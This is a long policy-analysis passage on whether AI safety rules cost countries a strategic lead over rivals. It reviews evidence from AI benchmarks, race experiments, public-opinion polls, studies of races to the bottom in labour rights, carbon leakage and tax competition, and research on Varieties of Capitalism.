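Abiri grants that AI raises real security problems and asks whether removing safety rules helps with them. He calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it holds only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, the rules slow development enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri's evidence that the gap between American and Chinese AI systems is shrinking comes from a website where users compare chatbots and from standard tests. Over 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. China narrowed the gap even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. But the tests probably exaggerate how close the systems are, because two systems near full marks will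 get similar scores even if one is much more capable.

A lag measured in time is more informative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a leading developer has roughly that long before rivals everywhere can use something comparable. The estimate can't include systems that developers keep secret, and it doesn't directly measure the gap between the United States and China.

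A four-month lead supports Abiri's claim that any particular advantage soon disappears. But the leader can still stay ahead indefinitely if the follower is always four months behind. If a safety rule slowed the leader by a tenth for two years and the follower kept its pace, the leader would lose 2.4 months, more than half of its lead. The follower might slow down too, since followers partly copy the leader. Even so, someone who thinks a four-month lead matters a great deal has a reason to worry about the rule.

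Abiri argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator, for example, lets firms test products under supervision, and this reduced the time they needed for authorization by 40%. Firms that completed the tests successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but that comparison is weak evidence of the scheme's effect, because successful firms would probably have attracted more money anyway.

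Some of Abiri's evidence weakens his own argument. To show that China regulates AI too, he cites a security assessment that delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, but this also shows that a rule can delay a developer by more than four months. Abiri says that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardized. He also accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing American banking reforms that raised the sector's costs by over $50 billion a year. His conclusion that a rule's design matters more than its existence is plausible, but opponents of any particular rule can still argue that it is badly designed.

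Abiri questions whether racing to develop AI gives a country a net gain in security, since the race can also endanger the country itself. Without oversight, he argues, AI makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later helps small groups build biological weapons, and may eventually escape human control. The rapid spread of AI makes these dangers worse, because adversaries get the same capabilities within months.

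Domestic rules can do less when models are available from abroad. An American requirement to test models for dangerous biological knowledge does not bind the developer of a foreign open-weight model that Americans can download. A requirement that laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA works better because it applies whichever model the customer used. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger for rules that protect particular targets at home than for rules on building models.

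Abiri allows that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as breakthroughs in defence. In some fields, a few months might be enough. For example, a state that finds software flaws before its rivals do can repair its own systems or attack theirs. But an army gains nothing from a model until it puts it into service, which can take longer than the lead lasts. According to the California court, the defence department took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its top-secret clearance. Once a company has clearance, its newer models can presumably enter service faster.

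Treating AI as a security matter doesn't have to mean deregulating it. Fear of China, which others used to argue against safety rules, also led the Biden administration to restrict exports of advanced chips. Abiri also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, while asking for fewer obstacles to deployment, proposed that federal agencies work with developers to assess powerful models and share classified intelligence about threats. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require secret information and staff with security clearances, which a consumer regulator usually lacks. But voters and most legislators may never see the results.

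## Experiments and surveys on rivalry and restraint

The race models assume that people take more risks when a rival might overtake them, and a securitizing move succeeds only if its audience accepts that the threat is real. Researchers can't easily run experiments on governments, so most have tested these ideas on members of the public.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and put them in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 players. Each player ran an imaginary company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. The race could end after any round from the fifth on, with a 20% chance each time. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

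Unsafe moves also earned more points in the round itself, but each one raised the risk that a player who won would then lose everything in a setback. For a player who always chose unsafe, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and it was a third as high for a player who chose unsafe in a third of the rounds.

These rules reward a player for being slightly less careful than a safe rival. In a race of nine rounds (the expected length) with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, after allowing for the 10% risk of a setback. Making only unsafe moves against the same rival would bring just 12 points.

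In practice, from the second round on, players chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how they raced, but the results supported neither prediction.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players made more unsafe moves, so people may not have been indifferent to the risk. But 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in behaviour is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age and similar factors.

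The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not predict. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who had just played safe and were roughly level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe (a log-odds coefficient of about 0.6). A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

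Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It gives a coefficient of 0.28, which would raise the same player's rate from 50% to only 57% and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. So players probably reacted to each other, but it is unclear how strongly.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, even though it is the claim in the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this result is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for the player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those in front were, if anything, more likely to make another.

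Imitation partly supports both sides of the argument about restraint. If players match a rival's unsafe moves, they also match its safe ones, so one side's restraint makes the other's more likely. But a player who stays safe throughout still loses the race if the rival makes one unsafe move.

The experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful, because every player had a rival. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt people who had no part in the race. Players were competing for £2, and unlike a democratic government, they didn't have to answer to voters or risk losing their country.

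### What people want when nobody mentions a rival

Democratic restraint also depends on whether the public wants it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and it was highest in China, at 5.6. But people can easily agree that a technology needs rules, so Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features.

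Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one proposal from each pair. A proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. A computer set these features at random, so proposals that favoured safety were on average the same as the others in every other respect, and if people picked them more often, safety was the reason.

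People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, the figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

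The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was too small to rule out chance. People in five countries preferred international rules, but the Chinese preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This is a problem for the hope that an international agreement will replace restraint by single countries, because the Chinese and American governments would both have to sign it. But Americans were indifferent to international rules rather than opposed to them, and a package of safety, government authority and international rules was fairly popular in both countries.

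Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs to people with none of these. The gap between safety and innovation was about 8.5 points smaller in the first group, which would include most legislators and senior officials.

About 39% of respondents failed an attention check. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably did not produce them. A bigger limitation is that nobody had to give anything up to a rival, and it is easier to choose safety over "innovation" in the abstract than over a factory that might move to Vietnam.

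### Rules or the lead over China

American pollsters have asked about China more directly, but their questions differ. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes two Change Research surveys that made voters choose between stricter rules and competitiveness. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked how much leadership matters, without asking respondents to weigh it against anything else.

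| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter AI rules at the price of "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive globally | A majority chose stricter rules |
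| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important it is for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | The importance of U.S. leadership in AI development and use, from 0 to 10 | 37% gave a 10, and 72% gave at least a 6 |

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government, paid for its survey with its own income and donations. Change Research and Pew published their surveys under their own names.

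RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view that AI is a competition the country must win, calling the answer "a resounding yes", but its survey question doesn't support so strong a claim. A voter who rates leadership at 8 out of 10 and safety at 9 counts toward RAND's 72%, but would choose stricter rules in the Change Research poll. Swartz reports this combination from March 2025, when a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and a majority preferred stricter rules if they had to choose.

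Some people also want to restrain rival countries. In an AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 63% of American voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14% disagreed.

The forced choice also has problems. It suggests that stricter rules might cause the country to lose its lead, which Abiri disputes. It leaves out how strict the rules would be and what would happen to a country in second place, and the word "potentially" makes the loss easier to accept. Many Americans may not think their country has a lead to lose. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans believe China is more advanced in developing AI, while 12% believe the United States is.

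*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from another poll. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work is threatened by AI, sponsored the poll and so had an interest in the result. The poll also seems to have compared how many people supported each position, which is a weaker test than making them choose between the two.

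Even a well-worded survey question can't reproduce the pressure of a real decision. A voter who chose stricter rules in April might change her mind after a Chinese military breakthrough, or still favor them but vote based on housing prices. The people who care most about leadership in AI may also have more influence at elections, because older people vote more. According to Pew, 56% of Americans aged 65 and over call it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Still, the polls suggest that a politician who wanted to restrain AI would not start out facing a hostile public.

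### When the rival is building weapons

Support for restraint is less firm on weapons. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but 53% supported it if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). A 2018 Brookings survey of adult internet users found a similar shift, with support for developing AI for warfare rising from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing it.

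These questions combine building a weapon with using it. A public opinion memo from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, separated the two. Only 21% of respondents wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted to research them without deploying them. When the question mentioned enemies who might use such weapons, 71% agreed that the country should still research and develop them, even if it chose not to deploy them. A government could respond to a rival's weapons programme in this way without letting machines choose targets.

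This dispute over wording is more than a decade old. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that most opposed fully autonomous weapons, including most of the military personnel in her sample. Michael Horowitz then ran experiments, published in *Research & Politics* in 2016, that put the weapons in different situations. Opposition fell when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives, and when other countries were developing them. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as later saying that once people hear that adversaries already have the technology, their "morals qualms go away".

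Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) objected that Horowitz had repeated a version of her question with added wording. Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, replied that his work had started from her survey. Their results are compatible because Carpenter measured what people think of the weapons, while Horowitz measured what they would accept in response to a rival. The objection to unilateral restraint concerns how people respond to a rival, and the evidence on weapons mostly supports that objection.

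Arguments about an arms race seem to have less effect than news of a rival's weapons. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several such arguments. All participants read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. One quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

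Participants then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also rated how much they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both statements, and the two ratings were almost uncorrelated.

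The article favoring investment made no detectable difference. The warning that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the one that quoted Hawking had no clear effect. Because only one of two similar warnings worked, the result may be partly due to who was quoted or to chance. Even the people who read no article had already heard about the race, so the experiment can't show how the race framing itself affects opinion.

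Researchers could test whether rivalry weakens support for AI rules by telling a random half of participants that China has rejected a particular rule, then asking everyone whether the United States should keep it. Apparently nobody has yet published such a test for ordinary AI regulation. The closest study, a small pilot titled *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, measured forecasts instead of support for a policy. Its 42 participants put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development by the United States and China at 19% when considering a scenario of AI-driven conflict, compared with 13% otherwise. The paper calls for larger experiments on other groups. The most useful would ask about several kinds of rule at once, because people who want to match a rival's weapons may not feel the need to match its insurance software.

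## Cross-country statistics on races to the bottom

Governments have competed over labour rights, pollution rules and taxes for decades, so researchers can check what they did when a rival lowered its standards. In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions lower their standards in response to each other's reductions. Falling standards alone don't prove that there is a race. Union rights weakened in many countries from the 1980s on, while trade was growing, but governments might have weakened them for domestic reasons such as a debt crisis or a change of ruling party.

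To tell a race from a shared decline, researchers test whether a country's standards fall when those of its closest competitors fall. They calculate a weighted average of the other countries' standards, called a spatial lag, which gives the closest competitors the most weight. Suppose a country has three rivals with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the first rival's score for labour rights drops by ten points and the others stay the same, the average drops by six. The researchers then estimate how far the country's own score moves with that average, after allowing for factors such as its income, growth and politics. If the estimate is 0.4, the country's score would be expected to fall by 2.4 points.

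### Studies that found a race in labour rights

Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, applied this method to 148 mostly developing countries between 1985 and 2002. Their measure of labour rights counts 37 kinds of violation of the rights to organize, bargain and strike. They weighted competitors by GDP, since large economies attract more foreign investment and other governments presumably watch them more closely. If every other country's score fell by one point, a country's own score fell by 0.41.

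With that response, each round of cuts is smaller than the last. If a shock lowers every country's score by one point, each government reacts to the others by lowering its own score another 0.41 points, then 0.17, and so on, for a total decline of about 1.7 points, leaving aside effects that carry over from year to year. Competition makes the decline worse but doesn't drive standards to zero.

The response was clearer in how countries treated unions in practice than in their laws. In countries whose labour rights were already weak, a typical fall in labour practices among their peers lowered their own by 4.3%, compared with 0.8% in countries with stronger rights. The journal version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years and also finds more competition in enforcement than in law.

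*Economic Competition, Policy Interdependence, and Labour Rights* (Wang 2018) found the same split between laws and enforcement in data from 1994 to 2009, using measures of competition for investment, for exports and against imports. Wang attributes it to the political and reputational damage of weakening a law. According to *Why Countries Use Trade Deals To Avoid Weakening Labor Laws*, a summary of his later work, governments under pressure from globalization rarely weaken their labour laws and may sign trade agreements instead. Relaxing enforcement is easier because few voters notice when a ministry sends out fewer inspectors. A government could keep a rule that people, not AI, must decide insurance claims, but stop checking how long adjusters spend on each file.

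These results depend heavily on how the researchers handle time. Weighting by GDP gives nearly every country the same spatial lag (the weighted average of other countries' scores), because the same large economies dominate each average. Anything that weakened unions in many countries at once could then look like governments reacting to one another. The usual remedy is to compare countries only within the same year, but when Davies and Vadlamannati tried this, their estimate went from 0.41 to −5.8. They attribute the change to the fact that each country's average leaves out its own score, which automatically gives a country with strong rights a lower average than a country with weak rights. They used a steady time trend instead, which doesn't remove sudden shocks. Their best evidence that shared shocks don't explain the result is that rights declined at similar rates in the strong and weak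 groups, while only the weak group responded much to its peers.

### Five corrections and no race

*Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) argues that the earlier studies measured competition badly, and makes five changes.

A positive link between countries' standards could mean that they improve together, so Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi kept only the cases in which competitors' standards had fallen since the year before. They also compared exports in more detail. Wang had sorted exports into ten broad categories, one of which contains both wood and steel products, though a country that sells plywood hardly competes with one that sells girders. Finally, they counted how much each competitor exports as well as what it exports, because China's labour practices should matter more to Cambodia than Cambodia's do to China.

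The other two changes are more technical. Researchers commonly scale the weights so that they add up to one for every country, which treats a closed economy like North Korea as if it were as exposed to competition as South Korea. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used a scaling that lets exposure differ. They also accounted for influence running in both directions, since a country's standards may affect its competitors' standards too. To do this, they used only the part of the competitors' standards that they could predict from those countries' level of democracy and their governments' ideology. This works if a change of government in one country affects union rights in another only by first changing union rights at home.

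Two data sets on union rights in practice have been used to test for a race to the bottom, one covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. A race would produce a clearly positive estimate. The estimate was 0.004 (standard error 0.025) in the older data and −0.025 (standard error 0.060) in the newer data, and neither differs detectably from zero. The result was the same for low- and middle-income countries alone, and when democracies were excluded.

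When Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi undid the corrections one at a time, they still found almost no sign of a race, except for a weak positive result with the ten broad export categories. So no single correction explains why the earlier studies got different results. Part of the reason may be that those studies measured other kinds of competition, especially for investment. It is also hard to say how large a race Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi could have missed, because their weights don't add up to one, so their estimates are not on the same scale as the 0.41.

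Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested separately for regulatory chill, which some scholars had thought impossible to measure because it consists of rules that never passed. They reasoned that if fear of competitors holds a government back, it should improve its standards once those competitors improve theirs. They found no evidence of this. But the test assumes that unions keep pushing for better standards and that a government worries less about competition when its rivals improve theirs. If a company threatens to leave for whichever country is cheapest, the government may still worry even after most rivals have improved their standards.

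Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi warn that their result covers competition for export markets and may not extend to competition for investment or against imports. Theory gives no clear prediction for investment. Im and McLaren (2021) point out that stronger bargaining rights can discourage a foreign company from investing but also transfer some of its profits to local workers, which gives a government a reason to strengthen those rights. Their preliminary tests found no strong evidence of an effect either way.

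Union rights are also only one kind of labour standard. Janz and Messerschmidt note that researchers lack comparable data across countries on most of the others, including working conditions, which may respond differently. For example, the Rana Plaza clothing factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,136 workers. Commentators cited by Im and McLaren say that stricter enforcement of safety rules afterwards seems to have sent some Western orders to Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia. A study of union rights would not detect orders moving in response to safety enforcement.

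### Carbon leakage in forecasts and in practice

A race to the bottom concerns how governments react, while leakage concerns how firms react, and either can happen without the other. Davies and Vadlamannati observe that politicians who believe investors will leave may cut standards even if the investors would have stayed.

Climate policy provides the best estimates of leakage, the share of a cut in emissions that is offset by increases elsewhere. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) compared several models of the world economy in which a group of developed countries cuts emissions enough to reduce the global total by 10%. Leakage ranged from 5% to 19%, with an average of 12%. Some of it occurred because factories elsewhere could undercut those that paid for carbon. The rest occurred because the countries cutting emissions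 bought less coal and oil, which made both cheaper for everyone else.

Forecasts of carbon leakage vary more widely across the whole literature. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected estimates from 25 modelling studies, which averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. Leakage fell by nearly five percentage points for each additional ten percentage points of global emissions the policy covered. In one of the models they reviewed, leakage through industrial competition was 28% if the EU acted alone and 3% if China joined.

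Even 27% is far below the 100% at which restraint becomes self-defeating, though rates above 100% are possible. Chen and colleagues cite Daubanes and colleagues (2021), who estimate a leakage rate of 42% for American electricity. As American power stations switched from coal to gas, coal exports and world gas production rose, and counting these increases might push the total past 100%.

Studies of actual policies have mostly found less leakage. Since 2005 the EU's emissions trading system has required power stations and many factories to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that the system had shifted trade towards goods made elsewhere. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked where multinationals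 produced their emissions between 2007 and 2014 and, according to Chen and colleagues, also found no significant leakage. But *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Wang and Kuusi) used newer data on the carbon content of trade and concluded that some leakage did occur.

Free allowances explain part of the gap between forecasts and observations. Suppose a steelworks emits 100 tonnes, an allowance for one tonne costs €20, and the government gives the company 90 allowances. The company pays €200 instead of €2,000. It still saves €20 for each tonne it cuts, because it can buy one allowance fewer or sell one it doesn't need. But it has much less reason to move abroad, especially if closing the plant would mean losing the free allowances. Most of the observational studies cover years when governments gave vulnerable industries generous free allowances.

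Carbon prices were also low for much of that time. The German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt 2026) attributes the scarce evidence of leakage to low prices and protective measures, and adds that companies can't easily relocate factories. Prices have since risen, with an allowance averaging about €80 in 2022 and 2023 and €65 in 2024 (European Commission 2025). From 2026 the EU is also gradually replacing free allowances with a charge on the carbon in imports. The reassuring results therefore come from a period when the restraint was fairly mild and governments shielded the firms most likely to leave.

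Forecasts and observations also measure different things. A model can add up leakage across the whole world economy, including through fuel prices, while a study of trade in steel or cement covers only that trade. But many models assume that capital can't move between countries, and Chen and colleagues found fairly consistent evidence that it does. French and German companies covered by the EU system put more of their investment abroad, and Chinese companies covered by local carbon markets opened subsidiaries outside them. The effect was stronger in industries that can move easily because they have little money tied up in buildings and machinery. If a company keeps its old plant running and builds the next one elsewhere, the move won't show up in trade figures for years.

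### Corporate taxes

The evidence that governments respond to one another is stronger for corporate taxes. Heimberger's *Corporate tax competition* (2021) pooled 604 estimates from 33 studies and concluded that countries do compete. It found no consistent sign that selective publication of striking results explained the pattern. The estimates depended on the choice of weights, so the dispute over how to identify a country's competitors arises here too.

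*Declining Effective Tax Rates of Multinationals* (Ducept and Godar, 2025) examined reforms in the EU between 2014 and 2022. It found that competition pushed high-tax countries towards lower taxes, though the likelihood of a tax cut also depended on which parties were in government. Governments had once tended to lower the tax rate while closing exemptions, but increasingly they also reduced the share of profits they taxed, often to support favoured industries. The official rate therefore shows only part of the decline, much as labour laws alone don't show the change in how countries treated unions.

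Taxes may be more vulnerable because a company can often move its profits while its factories and customers stay where they are. It can assign a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other branches pay to use it. A government that raises its tax rate can therefore lose revenue quickly, which is why governments later negotiated a global minimum tax. Moving a factory to escape a carbon price takes years and may cost more than it saves.

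### What might carry over to AI

None of these studies covers AI, so applying them to AI requires inference. Software operations seem likely to move abroad more easily than steel production. An insurer can rent computing power in another country within hours, and copying a program costs almost nothing. If industries that can relocate easily moved more of their investment in response to carbon prices, a business that consists mostly of software might move even more, and much sooner.

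Restrictions on AI could also have a counterpart to leakage through fuel prices. If companies in a large economy used AI much less, they would need less computing power, and it would become cheaper for everyone else. A broad restriction in the United States might free up enough computing power to matter, but a rule on insurance claims would not.

Other features of AI could reduce leakage. A carbon price applies where a factory emits, so a customer in Europe could buy foreign steel that wasn't subject to it. A rule that covers residents' insurance claims applies where the customers live, and they can still sue the insurer and pursue any assets it keeps in the country. Privacy law may also limit where the insurer can send their medical records.

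These ties are much weaker when the customers are abroad. A company in the restrained country that handles claims for foreign insurers can lose its clients to an automated competitor elsewhere without any policyholder at home being affected. Such a company resembles an exporting factory, except that its work can move faster. A single leakage rate for AI would therefore mean little, because the same rule could drive very little of one company's work abroad and almost all of another's.

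Governments' responses to each other's AI rules are harder to predict. The labour studies used 16 to 18 years of annual scores for well over a hundred countries, and still disagreed. Most AI laws are too new for such analysis. Researchers who want to do it later would need to start recording inspections, fines and exemptions now, because these may change before the wording of the laws does.

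## Why national economic institutions have stayed different

Rich countries have traded heavily with one another for decades, but they still organize work and finance in different ways. A typical American company can dismiss workers more or less at will. A large German company usually has employee representatives on its supervisory board and an elected works council that it must consult about layoffs. If competition gradually eliminated every rule that limits employers, these differences should have shrunk a great deal by now.

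Hall and Soskice (2001), in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, argued that national economic institutions have stayed different partly because companies benefit from the differences. In their account, a company's success depends on how well it works with others in five areas: settling pay and conditions with its workforce, finding people with the right skills, raising money from investors, dealing with suppliers and other firms, and getting its employees to share what they know.

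In a liberal market economy, companies handle these problems mostly through competition, formal contracts and orders from top management. Hall and Soskice put the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in this group. In a coordinated market economy, companies rely more on lasting relationships, which strong unions and employers' associations help maintain. Germany, Japan and eight smaller European countries are examples. France, Italy and Spain fit neither type well.

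### How German training depends on German finance

A German machine-tool maker that pays to train an apprentice risks losing her, as soon as she qualifies, to a rival that trains nobody. Pay agreements between unions and employers' associations make it harder for the rival to hire her away, because they set similar wages for similar skills across the industry. Employers' associations also press large companies to train their share of apprentices and check whether they do.

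The apprentice also takes a risk, because much of what she learns is useful only in that industry. She has more reason to accept that risk if she expects to keep her job for a long time, and a works council can protect her from arbitrary dismissal. But a company can promise long employment only if it can afford to keep its staff when profits fall in a recession. It needs what Hall and Soskice call patient capital, which is finance that doesn't depend on current profits.

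German investors could be patient because they knew a lot about the companies they funded. Companies owned shares in one another, sat on one another's boards and belonged to the same industry associations, so investors heard if a business was badly run. Hostile takeovers were also rare, so managers had less need to keep the share price high.

Now suppose the company has to rely on distant shareholders who judge it by its latest profits. Training an apprentice costs €20,000, and once trained she brings in €5,000 a year more than she costs. If she stays for ten years, the company gains €30,000. If the new shareholders insist on layoffs in every downturn and the average stay falls to three years, the company loses €5,000 on the same training.

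Hall and Soskice call two institutions complementary if the presence of one raises the returns from the other. In liberal economies, for example, a company that depends on the stock market needs to cut costs quickly, which is easier where it can lay people off, and workers who expect to change jobs often are better off with general skills. So a government can't simply copy one piece of another country's system. Hall and Soskice cite Pepper Culpepper's research on attempts to bring West German training to East Germany and France, which found that success depended heavily on having strong employers' organizations to support it.

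Complementarity can lead companies to defend one institution because they value another that depends on it. But it also means that if one institution gives way, the damage can spread to others. Hall and Soskice thought financial deregulation could unravel coordinated economies in this way.

### Why competition might deepen the differences

Hall and Soskice argue that companies in different countries respond to competition differently, whereas predictions of a race to the bottom tend to assume that they respond in the same way. They cite Michael Knetter's 1989 findings on how exporters responded when their national currency rose, making their goods more expensive abroad. British companies tended to pass the increase on to customers, protecting their profits. German companies held their prices and accepted lower profits to keep their market share, which they could do because their financing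 didn't depend on short-term profits and layoffs were difficult.

Countries can therefore specialize in what their institutions help companies do well. Coordinated economies should be better at incremental innovation, such as steady improvements to engines and machine tools, because skilled workers with secure jobs know enough to suggest changes and feel confident doing so. Liberal economies should be better at radical innovation, in fields like biotechnology, because a company can quickly hire a new team and let it go if the project fails. With more trade, each country can concentrate on its strengths, so its companies come to depend more on the institutions that support them.

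Some companies also move towards the more heavily regulated country. Hall and Soskice note that General Motors put an engine plant in Düsseldorf rather than Spain, while Nissan placed design work in California. They call this institutional arbitrage. Unlike regulatory arbitrage, it doesn't necessarily favour laxer rules, because a company may want the skilled workforce that comes with stricter ones.

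When foreign competition increases in a liberal economy, businesses tend to ask for deregulation and often get it. In a coordinated economy, many employers have invested in arrangements that deregulation would weaken, so some side with their workers to defend the rules. Union membership fits this prediction fairly well. Between 1950–73 and 1985–92, it fell from 29% to 15% of the workforce in the United States, but only from 38% to 37% in Germany.

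The theory doesn't imply that every rule will survive. Hall and Soskice say that some regulations make an economy less efficient or only enrich those they protect, and companies in general have no reason to defend these. Insurers would have reason to defend a rule that humans must decide claims if they competed on the skill of their adjusters. If the rule helped only policyholders, they would have to defend it through politics.

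### Testing the theory

In *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, Hall and Gingerich (2009) scored 20 rich countries on how far they coordinate labour relations and corporate finance. A score of 0 means that companies rely mainly on competitive markets, and a score of 1 means that they rely heavily on coordination with unions, investors and other firms. The scores are based on six measures from the early 1990s, including how often workers change jobs and how large the stock market is. The United States scored 0 on both scales, and Germany scored 0.92 for labour and 0.95 for finance. Countries that scored high on one scale generally scored high on the other (correlation 0.81).

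That the institutions occur together doesn't prove that they help each other. So Hall and Gingerich also examined economic growth between 1971 and 1997, allowing for factors such as a country's initial income and world demand. One of their models gives these predictions for annual growth per person:

| | Finance fully market-based | Finance fully coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Labour relations fully market-based | 2.99% | 0.61% |
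| Labour relations fully coordinated | 1.21% | 2.83% |

The two matching systems do about equally well, and much better than the mixed systems. If this is right, a coordinated country that adopts American finance while keeping its own labour institutions could do worse than one that changes nothing.

But the figures for the mixtures are extrapolations, because no real country comes close to either. The largest difference between any country's two scores is 0.27, for Belgium, while the figures in the table are for a difference of 1. Each country also has only one pair of scores for all 27 years, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of these institutions from anything else permanently different about the country. In one of Hall and Gingerich's four models, leaving out either Denmark or Italy makes the result statistically insignificant, although they call it remarkably robust to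 leaving countries out. The evidence for complementarity is therefore suggestive, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The claim about innovation has less support. Hall and Soskice compared German and American patents in 30 fields of technology and found that the two countries specialized in almost opposite fields in both 1983–84 and 1993–94. This fits the theory, but it covers only two countries. Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, tested the predictions more widely and found that the data did not support them. The favourable evidence depended heavily on including the United States, which differs from the other liberal economies in many ways, such as its size and spending on military research.

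If Taylor is right, national institutions probably stay different for reasons other than specialization in different kinds of innovation, and some of those reasons may have little to do with efficiency. *Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism* (Amable, 2016) treats institutions as political compromises reached under particular historical conditions. On that view, a training system survives as long as enough powerful groups want it, and it could end if their interests changed, even if it still worked well.

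### What lasted and what changed

Hall and Gingerich also compared the 1980s with the 1990s and early 2000s, a period of rapid growth in trade and international finance. Their averages for the two groups of countries include the following:

| | Coordinated, 1980s | Coordinated, later | Liberal, 1980s | Liberal, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workforce under collective agreements | 76% | 75% | 58% | 48% |
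| Average time in a job, in years | 9.5 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Strictness of employment protection (index) | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stock market value as a share of GDP | 28% | 69% | 47% | 79% |

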